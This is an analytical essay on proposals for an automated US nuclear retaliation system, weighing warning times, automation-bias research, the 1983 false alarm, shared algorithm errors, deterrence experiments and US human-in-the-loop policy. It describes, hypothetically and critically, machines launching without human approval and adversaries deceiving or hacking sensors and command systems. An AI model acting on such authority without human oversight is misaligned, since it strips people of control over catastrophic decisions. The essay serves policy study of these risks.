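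This assumes that the satellites still work. Hays warns that China and Russia are both fielding anti-satellite weapons, and that Russia may be planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. If an enemy blinded the infrared satellites first, the United States would lose the sensors on which Tracy and Wright's reassurance mainly depends. It would also have a very strong hint that something was about to happen, but would not know what or where.

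### If nobody sees the attack

Lowther and McGiffin's argument is strongest for stealthy cruise missiles used as "precursor" weapons against the command system, because the explosions might be the first sign of such an attack. O'Brien has no good answer beyond dispersing leaders and noting that the danger is old.

But an automated system has no good answer either, because it also has to detect the attack before it can respond. A faster decision helps only when the warning is too short for people and long enough for a machine:

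- time the machine needs < warning time < time people need

Here "warning time" means the time between detecting the attack and losing whatever the response depends on, such as a communication link or a missile in its silo. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people need 12 minutes to assess the attack, reach the president, get a decision and send the order, while a machine needs three. The outcome then depends on the kind of attack:

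- A glider from Russia gives 20 minutes or more if satellites see the launch. People have enough time.
- A Zircon that sensors spot at launch gives about four minutes. Only the machine is fast enough.
- A subsonic cruise missile that radar first detects 100 kilometers away gives nearly seven minutes. Again, only the machine is fast enough.
- The same missile at 30 kilometers gives two minutes, which is too short for both.
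- A missile that nobody detects gives no time at all.

Automation is therefore useful against a narrower range of attacks than Lowther and McGiffin suggest when they list all these weapons together. It could help with attacks launched from nearby and detected only a few minutes before impact. These attacks are also likely to be small, and the evidence for them weak, perhaps a few faint radar tracks off the coast. In some of these cases, better sensors could give people enough time to make the decision themselves. For example, a radar that detected the subsonic missile 200 kilometers away instead of 100 would give more than 13 minutes of warning.

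If nobody sees the missiles coming, retaliation can only begin after they explode. Soviet engineers built Perimeter for that case, so a real dead hand like Perimeter would suit Lowther and McGiffin's most worrying scenario better than the system they described.

Whether a warning would come early enough for a president to decide depends on where American radars can detect a small, low-flying missile and how quickly the officers on the conference calls work. The government keeps the details of both secret. Anyone allowed to see the results could learn the answer from tests with target missiles flying toward the coast, together with exercises in which a president took part.

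### Whether an order still gets through

Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed". A faster attack would catch more bombers on the ground and more missiles in their silos, but submarines at sea could still fire whether the warheads took 30 minutes to arrive or four.

Lowther and McGiffin replied to Field that a second strike means there has already been a first one, which is just as true of a prompt launch. Lowther gave a better answer in October 2019. His main concern, he wrote, was that a president might not be able to assess the attack, go through the options and direct a response before both the peacetime communication network and the "thin line" failed. On this view, the president has to decide before the links fail, no matter how many weapons survive.

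This is a different argument from the one about six-minute missiles, and geography limits how far the two can be combined. Offutt is about 1,300 kilometers from the nearest coast. A Zircon fired from the sea cannot reach it, and an ordinary cruise missile would have to fly over American territory for nearly an hour and a half. An enemy could hit Washington within minutes, but it would struggle to hit Washington and the inland command posts together without giving some of them time to react. Launchers hidden in shipping containers would get around this, but only if the enemy could smuggle them deep into the United States undetected.

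From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept an airborne command post in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack on its base could not destroy it. The United States no longer does this. If the aircraft now depend on a few minutes' warning to take off, an undetected cruise missile is a serious threat to them. The simplest remedy is to keep one in the air during a crisis, which requires fuel and crews but does not give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons.

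Lowther also worried about cyberattacks and about electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a wide area. Either could break many communication links at once, even with no missile heading for them. But an automated system would be affected too, because its order would have to reach the submarines, bombers and silos over the same links as the president's. Automation would help only if the system sent the order before the links failed and the president would have sent it after.

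This part of the dispute therefore depends on how long the thin line would last under attack. The people who run the system can judge that from exercises, equipment tests and studies of nuclear effects, but almost all of this evidence is secret. If the line would last for hours, Horowitz is right that losing a few minutes matters little. If it might fail in ten minutes, more submarines will not help, and the United States has to choose between building stronger links and sending the order sooner.

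## Could a machine be trusted to recognise an attack and choose the response?

A faster response is useful only if the machine identifies the attack correctly. Critics in 2019 doubted that software could reliably recognize an attack or choose a suitable response. Lowther and McGiffin answered mostly in 2024, when they described a system of narrow algorithms that check one another. Neither side gives a measured error rate for such a system, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as aviation and medicine.

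### Training on attacks that have never happened

Horowitz told Field that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so anyone who trains an early-warning algorithm is "relying entirely on simulated data". In a simulation, the designers decide what an attack looks like and how the sensors behave. The software may learn to recognise their idea of an attack but miss or misread a real one.

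In their 2024 War on the Rocks article, Lowther and McGiffin answered by pointing to the data that the present warning system already collects. Austin Long, an MIT nuclear specialist who used to work for the Joint Staff, makes a similar argument in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He writes that AI could compare new infrared and radar signals with records of earlier launches, and add intelligence on the readiness of an enemy's forces or the patrol patterns of its submarines. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of today's semi-automated system. But he gives no figures, and he is writing about software that informs people. He puts a machine that decides alone at the extreme end of the risk scale.

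How good the reply is depends on which question the software has to answer:

1. Is this source of heat a rocket?
2. What kind of rocket is it, and where is it going?
3. Is it an attack?
4. Which of the president's stored scenarios does it most resemble?

Test flights and space launches provide real data for the first two questions but not for the third, because a missile looks the same to an infrared sensor whether its owner meant to start a war or lost control of a test. These data also come from peacetime, when only a few rockets are in the air and every sensor is working. A large attack might involve hundreds of launches at once, along with jamming and damaged satellites.

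Programmers could avoid the need for training data by writing the rules themselves, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest for the top level of their 2024 design. But rules can fail in situations that nobody planned for, even predictable ones. Horowitz and colleagues cite the case of eight F-22 fighters in 2007, when a software fault disabled their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line.

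Careful testing can remove most faults of this kind. NASA eliminated almost all errors from the space shuttle's software, but that software had only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million in the F-35 fighter. A short program that matches attacks to scenarios might be checked as thoroughly as the shuttle's, but the network of sensors and computers that feeds it would be much harder to check.

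### The false alarm of 1983

Critics most often cite the false alarm of September 26, 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had to decide what to tell his superiors while a siren sounded and a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov said that the system had given the warning its "highest" level of confidence. He put the chance of a real attack at 50/50, had "a funny feeling" in his gut, and reported a malfunction.

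A machine that launched whenever the satellites reported an attack with the highest confidence would have started a nuclear war. Setting a stricter threshold would not have helped, because the warning was already at the top of the scale. Lowther and McGiffin, however, endorse the existing rule that radars must confirm what the satellites report. If their system kept that rule in automatic mode, it would have handled the 1983 signal like this:

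1. Several algorithms examine the satellite data. The sunlight has misled the sensors themselves, so the algorithms may all report a launch. If they disagree, a person steps in.
2. The system waits for the radars. There are no missiles, so the radars detect nothing.
3. Without confirmation, the system does not authorize a response.

The system would have avoided war without needing anyone's gut feeling. Petrov's case is therefore better evidence for requiring a second kind of sensor than for requiring a human decision. But waiting for the radars takes time, and Lowther and McGiffin want automation for attacks that leave very little. A radar might detect a hypersonic glider only two or three minutes before it arrived. If the designers dropped the radar check to save those minutes, they would bring back the 1983 danger of acting on a false satellite alarm.

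The case is also weaker evidence about human judgment than its fame suggests. Petrov's job was to warn the Soviet leaders, who would still have had to decide whether to launch. He estimated that he was as likely to be wrong as right, and a different officer might have reported an attack. This fits Lowther's complaint that skeptics demand perfection from machines but forgive people their mistakes. Horowitz told Field he worried that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that nobody is in Petrov's position at all.

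### People who believe the machine

Horowitz was referring to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The experiment Field mentions, about pilots and an engine fire, comes from research on airline cockpits. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave misleading information.

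Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the engine-fire trial. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire during the flight, "virtually all" of the pilots shut the engine down. Afterward they wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. According to Field, some also remembered supporting evidence that had never existed.

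The trial shows that trained people can break a rule they know and agree with. It does not show how many would have shut down the engine without an automated warning. Aviation Today cites a separate study in which 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

The best numbers come from a simpler experiment with students. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave a false instruction in six and stayed silent in another six. The average results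 were:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events on which the aid stayed silent | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | No instructions |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

The aid improved the overall score. But on the 12 events where it failed, students who had it were right fewer than six times on average, while those without it were right almost every time. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six false instructions, and only one followed none. Yet these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent.

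In most jobs, the better average would be a good reason to install the aid, but every alarm of a missile attack on the United States has so far been false. How people behave when the machine is wrong therefore matters most, and the aid did harm in those cases. Still, the students were earning course credit and had nothing at stake, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to a command post.

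Experience seems to protect people only partly from a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The suggestions' error rate was deliberately high, so the results do not show how often radiologists go wrong in practice. In a nuclear crisis, the officers might resemble the experienced radiologists, and a president who had never practiced would be closer to the inexperienced ones.

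The closest military parallel is the American Patriot air-defense system. In 2003, Patriot crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft that their automated radars had misidentified. According to Horowitz and colleagues, people made the final decision in both cases, and Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot crews now train for such situations, which suggests that training is one remedy.

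People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after each had made a mistake. People might therefore disbelieve a warning of a real attack if the system had recently given a false alarm.

Lowther and McGiffin could cite most of the evidence on automation bias to support their own view that people make bad decisions under stress. But it is a problem for manual mode, the more cautious part of their design, which relies on the president's judgment to catch a mistaken recommendation. It matters less for automatic mode, where the only person who could trust the machine too much is the president who switched it on.

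Long's paper for the Federation of American Scientists suggests that the risk might begin with the tools that help a president choose a response. The current tool is a binder known as the Black Book. A tablet could show the same pages or link them to databases. More advanced software could work out what the president was trying to ask, then recommend courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks. Long thinks each step probably adds risk. Manual mode goes straight to a recommendation, which presidents may find especially hard to reject because it was originally their own choice.

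### Sensors that an enemy has deceived or destroyed

Engineers usually test software on data that nobody has tampered with. O'Brien objected that an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and attack the sensors themselves once a war began. Machine learning is particularly vulnerable to false data. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a specially crafted signal can make a neural network misidentify its input with high confidence, and in 2019 nobody knew of a full solution.

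A country has little reason to trick the United States into launching a nuclear strike against it, so most attempts to deceive an automated system would aim to hide an attack or to cover ordinary military movements. The system might then miss a real attack or call in a person too late. A third country or a terrorist group might have more reason to fake an attack. An enemy's decoys and jamming could also look like the start of an attack, even if nobody meant them to.

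Destroyed sensors are the harder problem for the 2024 design. Suppose the president sets the system to automatic in a crisis with China. A conventional war breaks out, and China disables an infrared satellite because it helps American forces shoot down Chinese conventional missiles. If the system treats the loss as a sign of nuclear attack, it might start a nuclear war by mistake. If it still requires confirmation from both satellites and radars, it might not respond to a real attack through the gap in satellite coverage. If it calls in a person, the response is no longer automatic.

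Lowther and McGiffin propose redundancy so that no single failure disables the system. If one satellite failed, others might cover the gap. But the proposal's rule for calling in a person applies when algorithms disagree, and Lowther and McGiffin do not say what happens when a sensor stops reporting.

People would struggle too, as O'Brien admits. He cites the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who compared leaders in such a war to a navigator using "dead reckoning", estimating a ship's position from its last known location, speed and heading. A president in that position would at least know that the information was old. Software could also track the age of each report, but its designers would have to decide in peacetime how old was too old.

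### The comparison with Go, and language models

O'Brien is right that both players of Go can see the whole board, but the point is a little unfair to Lowther and McGiffin. They brought up AlphaGo Zero partly to explain why nuclear war is harder, since a program cannot practice it. Computers can also overcome the problem of hidden information, as programs had beaten professional poker players before 2019. But poker has fixed rules and an agreed way of counting the winnings, and a program can play millions of hands. In a nuclear crisis, the other side may break any rule the programmers assumed, and people on the same side may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

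The 2024 design largely avoids the comparison because its narrow algorithms only have to classify the opening attack, not play out a war. The system then looks up a response that the president has chosen. This removes the need for the strategic skill that O'Brien doubted a computer could have, but the system also does not model what the enemy would do next. If the first response led to a second attack, the system would need another set of scenarios or a president to choose the next response.

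Much of the recent concern about AI in nuclear decisions involves large language models, a different kind of software. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that these models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He cites no test to show this, and the models have improved since. At a Federation of American Scientists roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, several participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. This unevenness makes it hard to certify a model as reliable in general.

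Neither judgment applies directly to a system that compares an attack with stored scenarios, nor do wargames in which language models play national leaders. Those games could show whether a model tends to escalate when it can choose its own moves, but the 2024 system could choose only from the president's list. It would more likely fail because of a wrong classification or a poor match.

The separation is not complete. Lowther and McGiffin include natural language processing among the tools that could be useful in their system, though they do not let it choose the response. Shanahan also warns that a language model outside the nuclear system might shape an intelligence assessment without leaders knowing. A president might set the 2024 system to automatic because of such an assessment, so a language model could influence the decision to switch on the matching rules even if the rules themselves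 worked perfectly. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### How much protection agreement gives

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard, the rule that several algorithms must agree, is much weaker if the algorithms share even a few of their errors. An illustrative calculation with invented figures shows by how much. Suppose two algorithms each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 cases:

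- If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in the same case once in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).
- If 5 percent of the false alarms have a cause that affects both algorithms, they raise one together about five times in a million (0.05 × 1/10,000), which is some 500 times as often.

If the system assessed 1,000 events a year, the first rate would mean one joint false alarm in 100,000 years, and the second would mean one in about 200 years. Adding a third algorithm would barely help if the same causes led all three to make the same errors.

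Several algorithms could make the same mistake for the same reason. The reflected sunlight behind the 1983 false alarm would have reached every algorithm that used the same satellite data. A training tape like the one that ran on NORAD's computers in 1979 could give all of them the same convincing simulated attack, and if it also supplied false radar data, it would defeat the radar check. Algorithms of different design might also have learned from the same simulated attacks. Shanahan adds that an error in one AI model could spread to others through connected systems.

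Ordinary testing could not confirm the better figure. To be 95 percent confident that joint false alarms happen less than once in 100 million cases, testers would need about 300 million independent, realistic cases with no joint false alarms. There have been far fewer real rocket launches than that, so almost all the cases would be simulated, and Horowitz's objection about simulated data would apply to the tests as well. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable supported repeatedly testing the people and the AI together, which would at least show whether officers caught the errors that the algorithms shared.

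Requiring unanimity also delays the response to a real attack whenever one algorithm misses it, because a person then has to look at the evidence and decide. The system was supposed to remove that delay. The person may also be badly prepared. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt his or her own judgment before doubting the computer. With a missile six minutes away, an officer might have time for little more than agreeing with one of the algorithms.

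One panelist at the roundtable argued that delay can help calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and other human contacts time to work. Lowther and McGiffin would answer that this time may not exist once missiles are in flight.

Letting any two of the three algorithms decide could recover some of the speed. If each recognized 95 percent of real attacks and their misses were independent, the system would recognize more than 99 percent without calling anyone. False alarms would hardly become more frequent, since most would come from shared causes that mislead all three algorithms. Stopping those false alarms requires a check that uses different data, such as a separate radar or a telephone call, which takes time.

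## Would an automatic threat deter better?

Even a system that never mistook a false alarm for an attack would be worth building only if it made a real attack less likely. Lowther and McGiffin argue that it would, because an adversary has less reason to launch a surprise attack, or one that kills the president, if it believes retaliation will follow anyway. In their 2024 War on the Rocks article, they write that a dead hand "complicates adversary calculations" and that Russia and China must understand that the United States can always respond to a nuclear strike.

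An adversary could doubt that the United States would retaliate because it thinks the attack would leave the country unable to give the order, or because it thinks a surviving president would choose not to. Lowther and McGiffin worry mostly about whether the United States could retaliate, while the theory of automatic threats and the experiments that test it are mostly about whether a president would choose to.

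### Why giving up the choice could help

Retaliating after a nuclear attack does not undo it and may provoke another. A president who cared only about saving American lives might therefore not retaliate, and an adversary who expected this might risk an attack. Herman Kahn and the economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

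A machine that retaliates automatically makes a nuclear threat more credible, because it will strike back even if retaliation no longer makes sense. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) quotes Schelling, who wrote that the more automatic such a "little black box" is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". But it also quotes his warning that such a device "automatically engulfs us both in war" if the wrong combination comes up on any given day.

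But an American president's threat to retaliate may be credible without automation. Johnson cites research by Rose McDermott and colleagues, who argue that the desire for revenge explains why leaders readily commit to retaliation that looks irrational. An adversary who expects the president to want revenge already has good reason to believe the threat.

The adversary also has to know about the threat. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will go off by itself if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. American leaders learn of it only after a rogue general has sent his bombers, a few days before the Soviet leader had planned to announce it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, admires the machine because no human can interfere with it, but points out that it is useless if nobody knows it exists.

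Perimeter had the same defect as a deterrent, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Horowitz and colleagues add that when countries see the purpose of automation so differently, one may misjudge the risks that another is willing to run. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal avoids the film's mistake, because the president would tell the adversary when the system was on automatic. However, they suggest that the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to deter an American attack on its leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy.

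### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective in *Out of the Loop* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments in Britain, recording their predictions before collecting the data. The journal *International Organization* published a revised version, *Delegating Destruction*, in January 2026.

They set their scenario in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The warning came in three versions:

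- **Ambiguous:** Putin says that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack, but does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack. He keeps control of the decision, and British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.
- **Automated:** Putin makes the same explicit threat, but Russian AI will launch by itself if it detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Intelligence confirms that the system is on.

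Everyone read the ambiguous version first. In the two studies of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz then randomly gave each person either the explicit or the automated version. The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. For the second, they removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because these might have exaggerated the difference. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read all three versions, with the last two in random order.

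Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They also said whether they would support Britain in crossing it.

Mentioning nuclear weapons openly made a clear difference. In the first study, 35 percent of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56 percent after an explicit or automated nuclear threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The type of threat made less difference to the MPs, who on average put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 percent after the explicit one and 39.1 percent after the automated one.

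The further effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control, varied from study to study:

| Study | Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to back down | Expected accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Greater | More than 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points greater | No significant difference |

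In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the explicit one. But with a computer in control, about four in ten respondents still wanted Britain to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes they found "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a War on the Rocks article.

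The result for the MPs rests on few people, since nine percentage points of 117 is about ten MPs. On the full seven-point scale of support, the difference was only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if automation had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A note to the results suggests that the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. If so, a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold.

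It is also odd that the MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not think Russia any more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are possible, but they differ from Schelling's mechanism, in which the target backs down because it thinks the threat is more likely to be carried out. The public in the first study behaved more as Schelling's theory predicts.

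The public's fear of accidents could help or hurt the country making the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might push the target to back down. But they had asked about accidental use when NATO had not crossed the line, and a threat works best if the target can escape punishment by complying. Backing down would reduce the danger of an accident only if it ended the crisis and Russia then switched the system off.

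### What the experiments say about an American dead hand

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would help an aggressor keep what it had seized. In their scenario, Putin's threat is hard to believe because Britain has nuclear weapons and could retaliate, which leaves a lot of doubt that automation could remove. The American threat to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons is much easier to believe, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such threats already seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland.

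The experiments also don't test doubts about a country's ability to launch, the problem that most worries Lowther and McGiffin. In the scenario, the only doubt is whether Russia would choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might, in theory, help a country without a secure second strike, because killing its leaders would no longer prevent retaliation, but they leave that to future research.

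A simple calculation shows when this could matter. Let *q* be the probability, in the adversary's eyes, that the American system is on automatic, *a* the probability that the system would then retaliate, and *h* the probability that people would retaliate without it. The adversary should then put the chance of retaliation at:

- q × a + (1 − q) × h

Suppose, with invented figures, that the adversary thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system is on, and a 95 percent chance that it would work:

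- If people would retaliate 90 percent of the time anyway, the total is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 92.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points.
- If a decapitation strike would cut human retaliation to 30 percent, the total is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5 percent, a gain of 32.5 points.

An American dead hand would therefore add much deterrence only if an adversary thought it had a good chance of stopping every surviving commander from sending an order to retaliate. The submarines at sea and the airborne command posts exist partly to prevent that. Even a 30 percent chance of losing its cities might deter a government, although a desperate one might accept the risk.

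The experiments would be more relevant if Lowther and McGiffin meant "any strike" to include non-nuclear attacks. The United States would then be threatening nuclear war over conventional missiles, much as Putin does in the scenario. Automation might make that threat more believable, but it would also commit the country to a nuclear war that a president might want to avoid.

The respondents were also British. The American system would have to deter Russian, Chinese or North Korean leaders, who know more about their own forces and may think differently about risk.

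### How an adversary might react

An adversary might not believe that the system was on. Horowitz and colleagues raised this objection to automated threats in general in 2019. An adversary cannot see automation because it is in the software, so a country that relies on it is like a driver in a game of chicken "tearing out the steering wheel" without being able to throw it out of the window. The country gives up its freedom to change course, but the other side does not know that it has done so.

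Schwartz and Horowitz add that no government is likely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control, and a government that could gain from an automated threat has a reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest ways to make the claim more believable, such as a demonstration, private messages to the adversary, and public statements that would embarrass a leader caught lying. The adversary's own spies might also confirm it. But a demonstration could show only that the software recognizes a simulated attack, not that it controls real missiles.

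Lowther and McGiffin do not say how an adversary could check the president's announcement. Their design makes the problem a little worse, because the president could switch the system back to manual at any time, whereas the driver in Kahn and Schelling's game throws away the steering wheel and cannot take back control. An adversary might believe the announcement and still expect a frightened president to reverse the decision.

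Schwartz and Horowitz's later work gives them a partial answer. A threat can deter without being certain, because an adversary who thinks the system *might* be on has some reason to be careful. No one knows how doubtful the threat could be and still deter, because respondents in the experiments learned from intelligence agencies that the system was on.

An adversary might also build its own dead hand. Horowitz and colleagues do not say that others would copy an American one, but their theory implies that countries that doubt their ability to retaliate would be the most likely to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reaches much the same conclusion about newer forms of AI. China might be one such country because, according to Horowitz and colleagues, its officials worry more about failing to detect a disarming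 attack than about a false alarm. A Chinese system built with those priorities would be more likely to launch by mistake. If the American system was also set to launch automatically, it would correctly detect that launch as an attack and retaliate, even though neither government had decided to go to war.

Lowther's answer in 2019 was that Russia and China have no moral qualms about automation, and Russia already has Perimeter. But an American system could still give a hesitant government a reason or an excuse to go ahead with its own.

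An adversary could try to disable the system instead of copying it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer gave some teams of officers, officials and academics a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. Many teams used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the teams that had it went on to launch a nuclear attack. The games did not involve a dead hand, but an adversary who thought it had secretly switched one off would no longer fear automatic retaliation.

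The most dangerous reaction would be for an adversary to mistake the switch to automatic for preparation for war. Horowitz and colleagues, writing about warning software, observe that a country getting ready to launch under attack may look much like one getting ready to strike first. The same confusion could arise here. A president planning a first strike would have a reason to put the system on automatic, so that retaliation would continue if the enemy's reply killed the leadership. An adversary that saw the switch might therefore strike first, especially if American bombers and submarines were also on higher alert. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

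Lowther and McGiffin hope the announcement would calm a crisis, but they do not discuss whether it could. They could argue that a government with no plans to attack has nothing to fear from a system that only retaliates, and that an open announcement is less alarming than a secret switch. These arguments would reassure an adversary only if it trusted both the president's intentions and the software.

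The British experiments modestly support them. Explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want to spend more on defense, but automation did not significantly increase either effect. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of Russia was already so high that it had little room to rise. Their respondents also had time to fill in a questionnaire, while a Russian or Chinese leader might have to judge within minutes whether an American attack was coming.

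## What US officials and Congress did with the idea

Public sources give no sign that any US official or agency adopted, funded or endorsed Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. The general in charge of the Pentagon's AI center rejected it within weeks. Nobody outside the government can rule out secret work, because much of NC3 is classified. Officials do want AI to help with warning, planning and communications, which is different from automatic launch.

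### The first official answers

When the article appeared, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan was director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces. He had read the article, and at a Georgetown University conference in September 2019 he said his "immediate answer" to the claim that America needs a dead hand was "No. We do not," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*. He said the Defense Department had "no stronger proponent" of AI than him, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused.

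Shanahan gave two reasons. He called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision", and he thought the technology was immature and needed a lot of testing. Only the first reason would still rule out a dead hand once the software improved, and he did not say in 2019 which mattered more. By 2025, his objection no longer depended on the state of the technology. In an article for the Arms Control Association that year, he expected AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, but still insisted that the launch decision must remain human.

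Shanahan's answer in 2019 was only an opinion, though, because his center had no part in modernizing NC3. It was working on projects such as predicting breakdowns in helicopter engines. Strategic Command was the lead for NC3, and its former head, General Hyten, sounded more open to AI, saying it could play an important part in the system. He and Shanahan disagreed about how cautious to be, but not about whether AI should order a launch.

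Reiner and Wehsener suspected that an intense debate inside the government lay behind the article. They cited Hyten's remark and two other pieces of evidence. The director of Strategic Command's new NC3 Enterprise Center had called for more data scientists and machine-learning engineers, and a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was studying where new kinds of AI would affect national security.

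This evidence shows that officials were thinking about AI in NC3, but not that they were divided over automatic launch. That would require at least one official in favor of it, and Reiner and Wehsener name none. Lowther's complaint that too few people pay attention to NC3 also weakens their claim slightly, since it would be an odd complaint if the government were already arguing about it intensely. He may have meant the public, and his courses would have brought him into contact with officers who knew of any such argument. Still, Reiner and Wehsener's article is the only evidence of a debate about a dead hand.

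### The promise to keep a human in the loop

The Biden administration set out the clearest official position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's main statement of nuclear policy. The administration promised that "in all cases" the United States would "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Members of Congress quoted this promise in the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a bill reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

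This was executive branch policy, not law, so a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

While the promise stands, it is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin described in 2024. It calls for a human in the loop for all critical actions, which during an attack include confirming the warning, picking the response and sending the order. In automatic mode, no person has to approve any of these unless the algorithms disagree. Lowther and McGiffin might argue that the president is the human in the loop, having chosen the responses in peacetime and switched the system on, but the promise also covers the actions taken during the attack.

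Giving the president a button to cancel the response would not meet the 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop." A president who could only cancel would be "on the loop." Breaking Defense noted in 2019 that the Pentagon had begun to use that term for AI and weapons, partly because some operations move too fast to wait for a person. Manual mode fits the promise better, since the president still decides. Even in manual mode, the word "informing" in the promise suggests that people should check the warning before it reaches the president.

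In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States joined Britain and France in a similar pledge to keep "human control and involvement" in the same critical actions. The paper did not mention AI and is not a treaty. The State Department went further in February 2023, when it put a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions into a draft declaration on military AI. The final declaration has no such sentence and does not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan points out, so a government that endorses it makes no promise about a dead hand.

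### The bill that failed and the provision that passed

According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, sponsored a bill in 2023 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. It would have prohibited spending federal money on using "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or choose targets for one.

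The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of two things:

- "the selection and engagement of targets"
- "the time, location, and manner of use"

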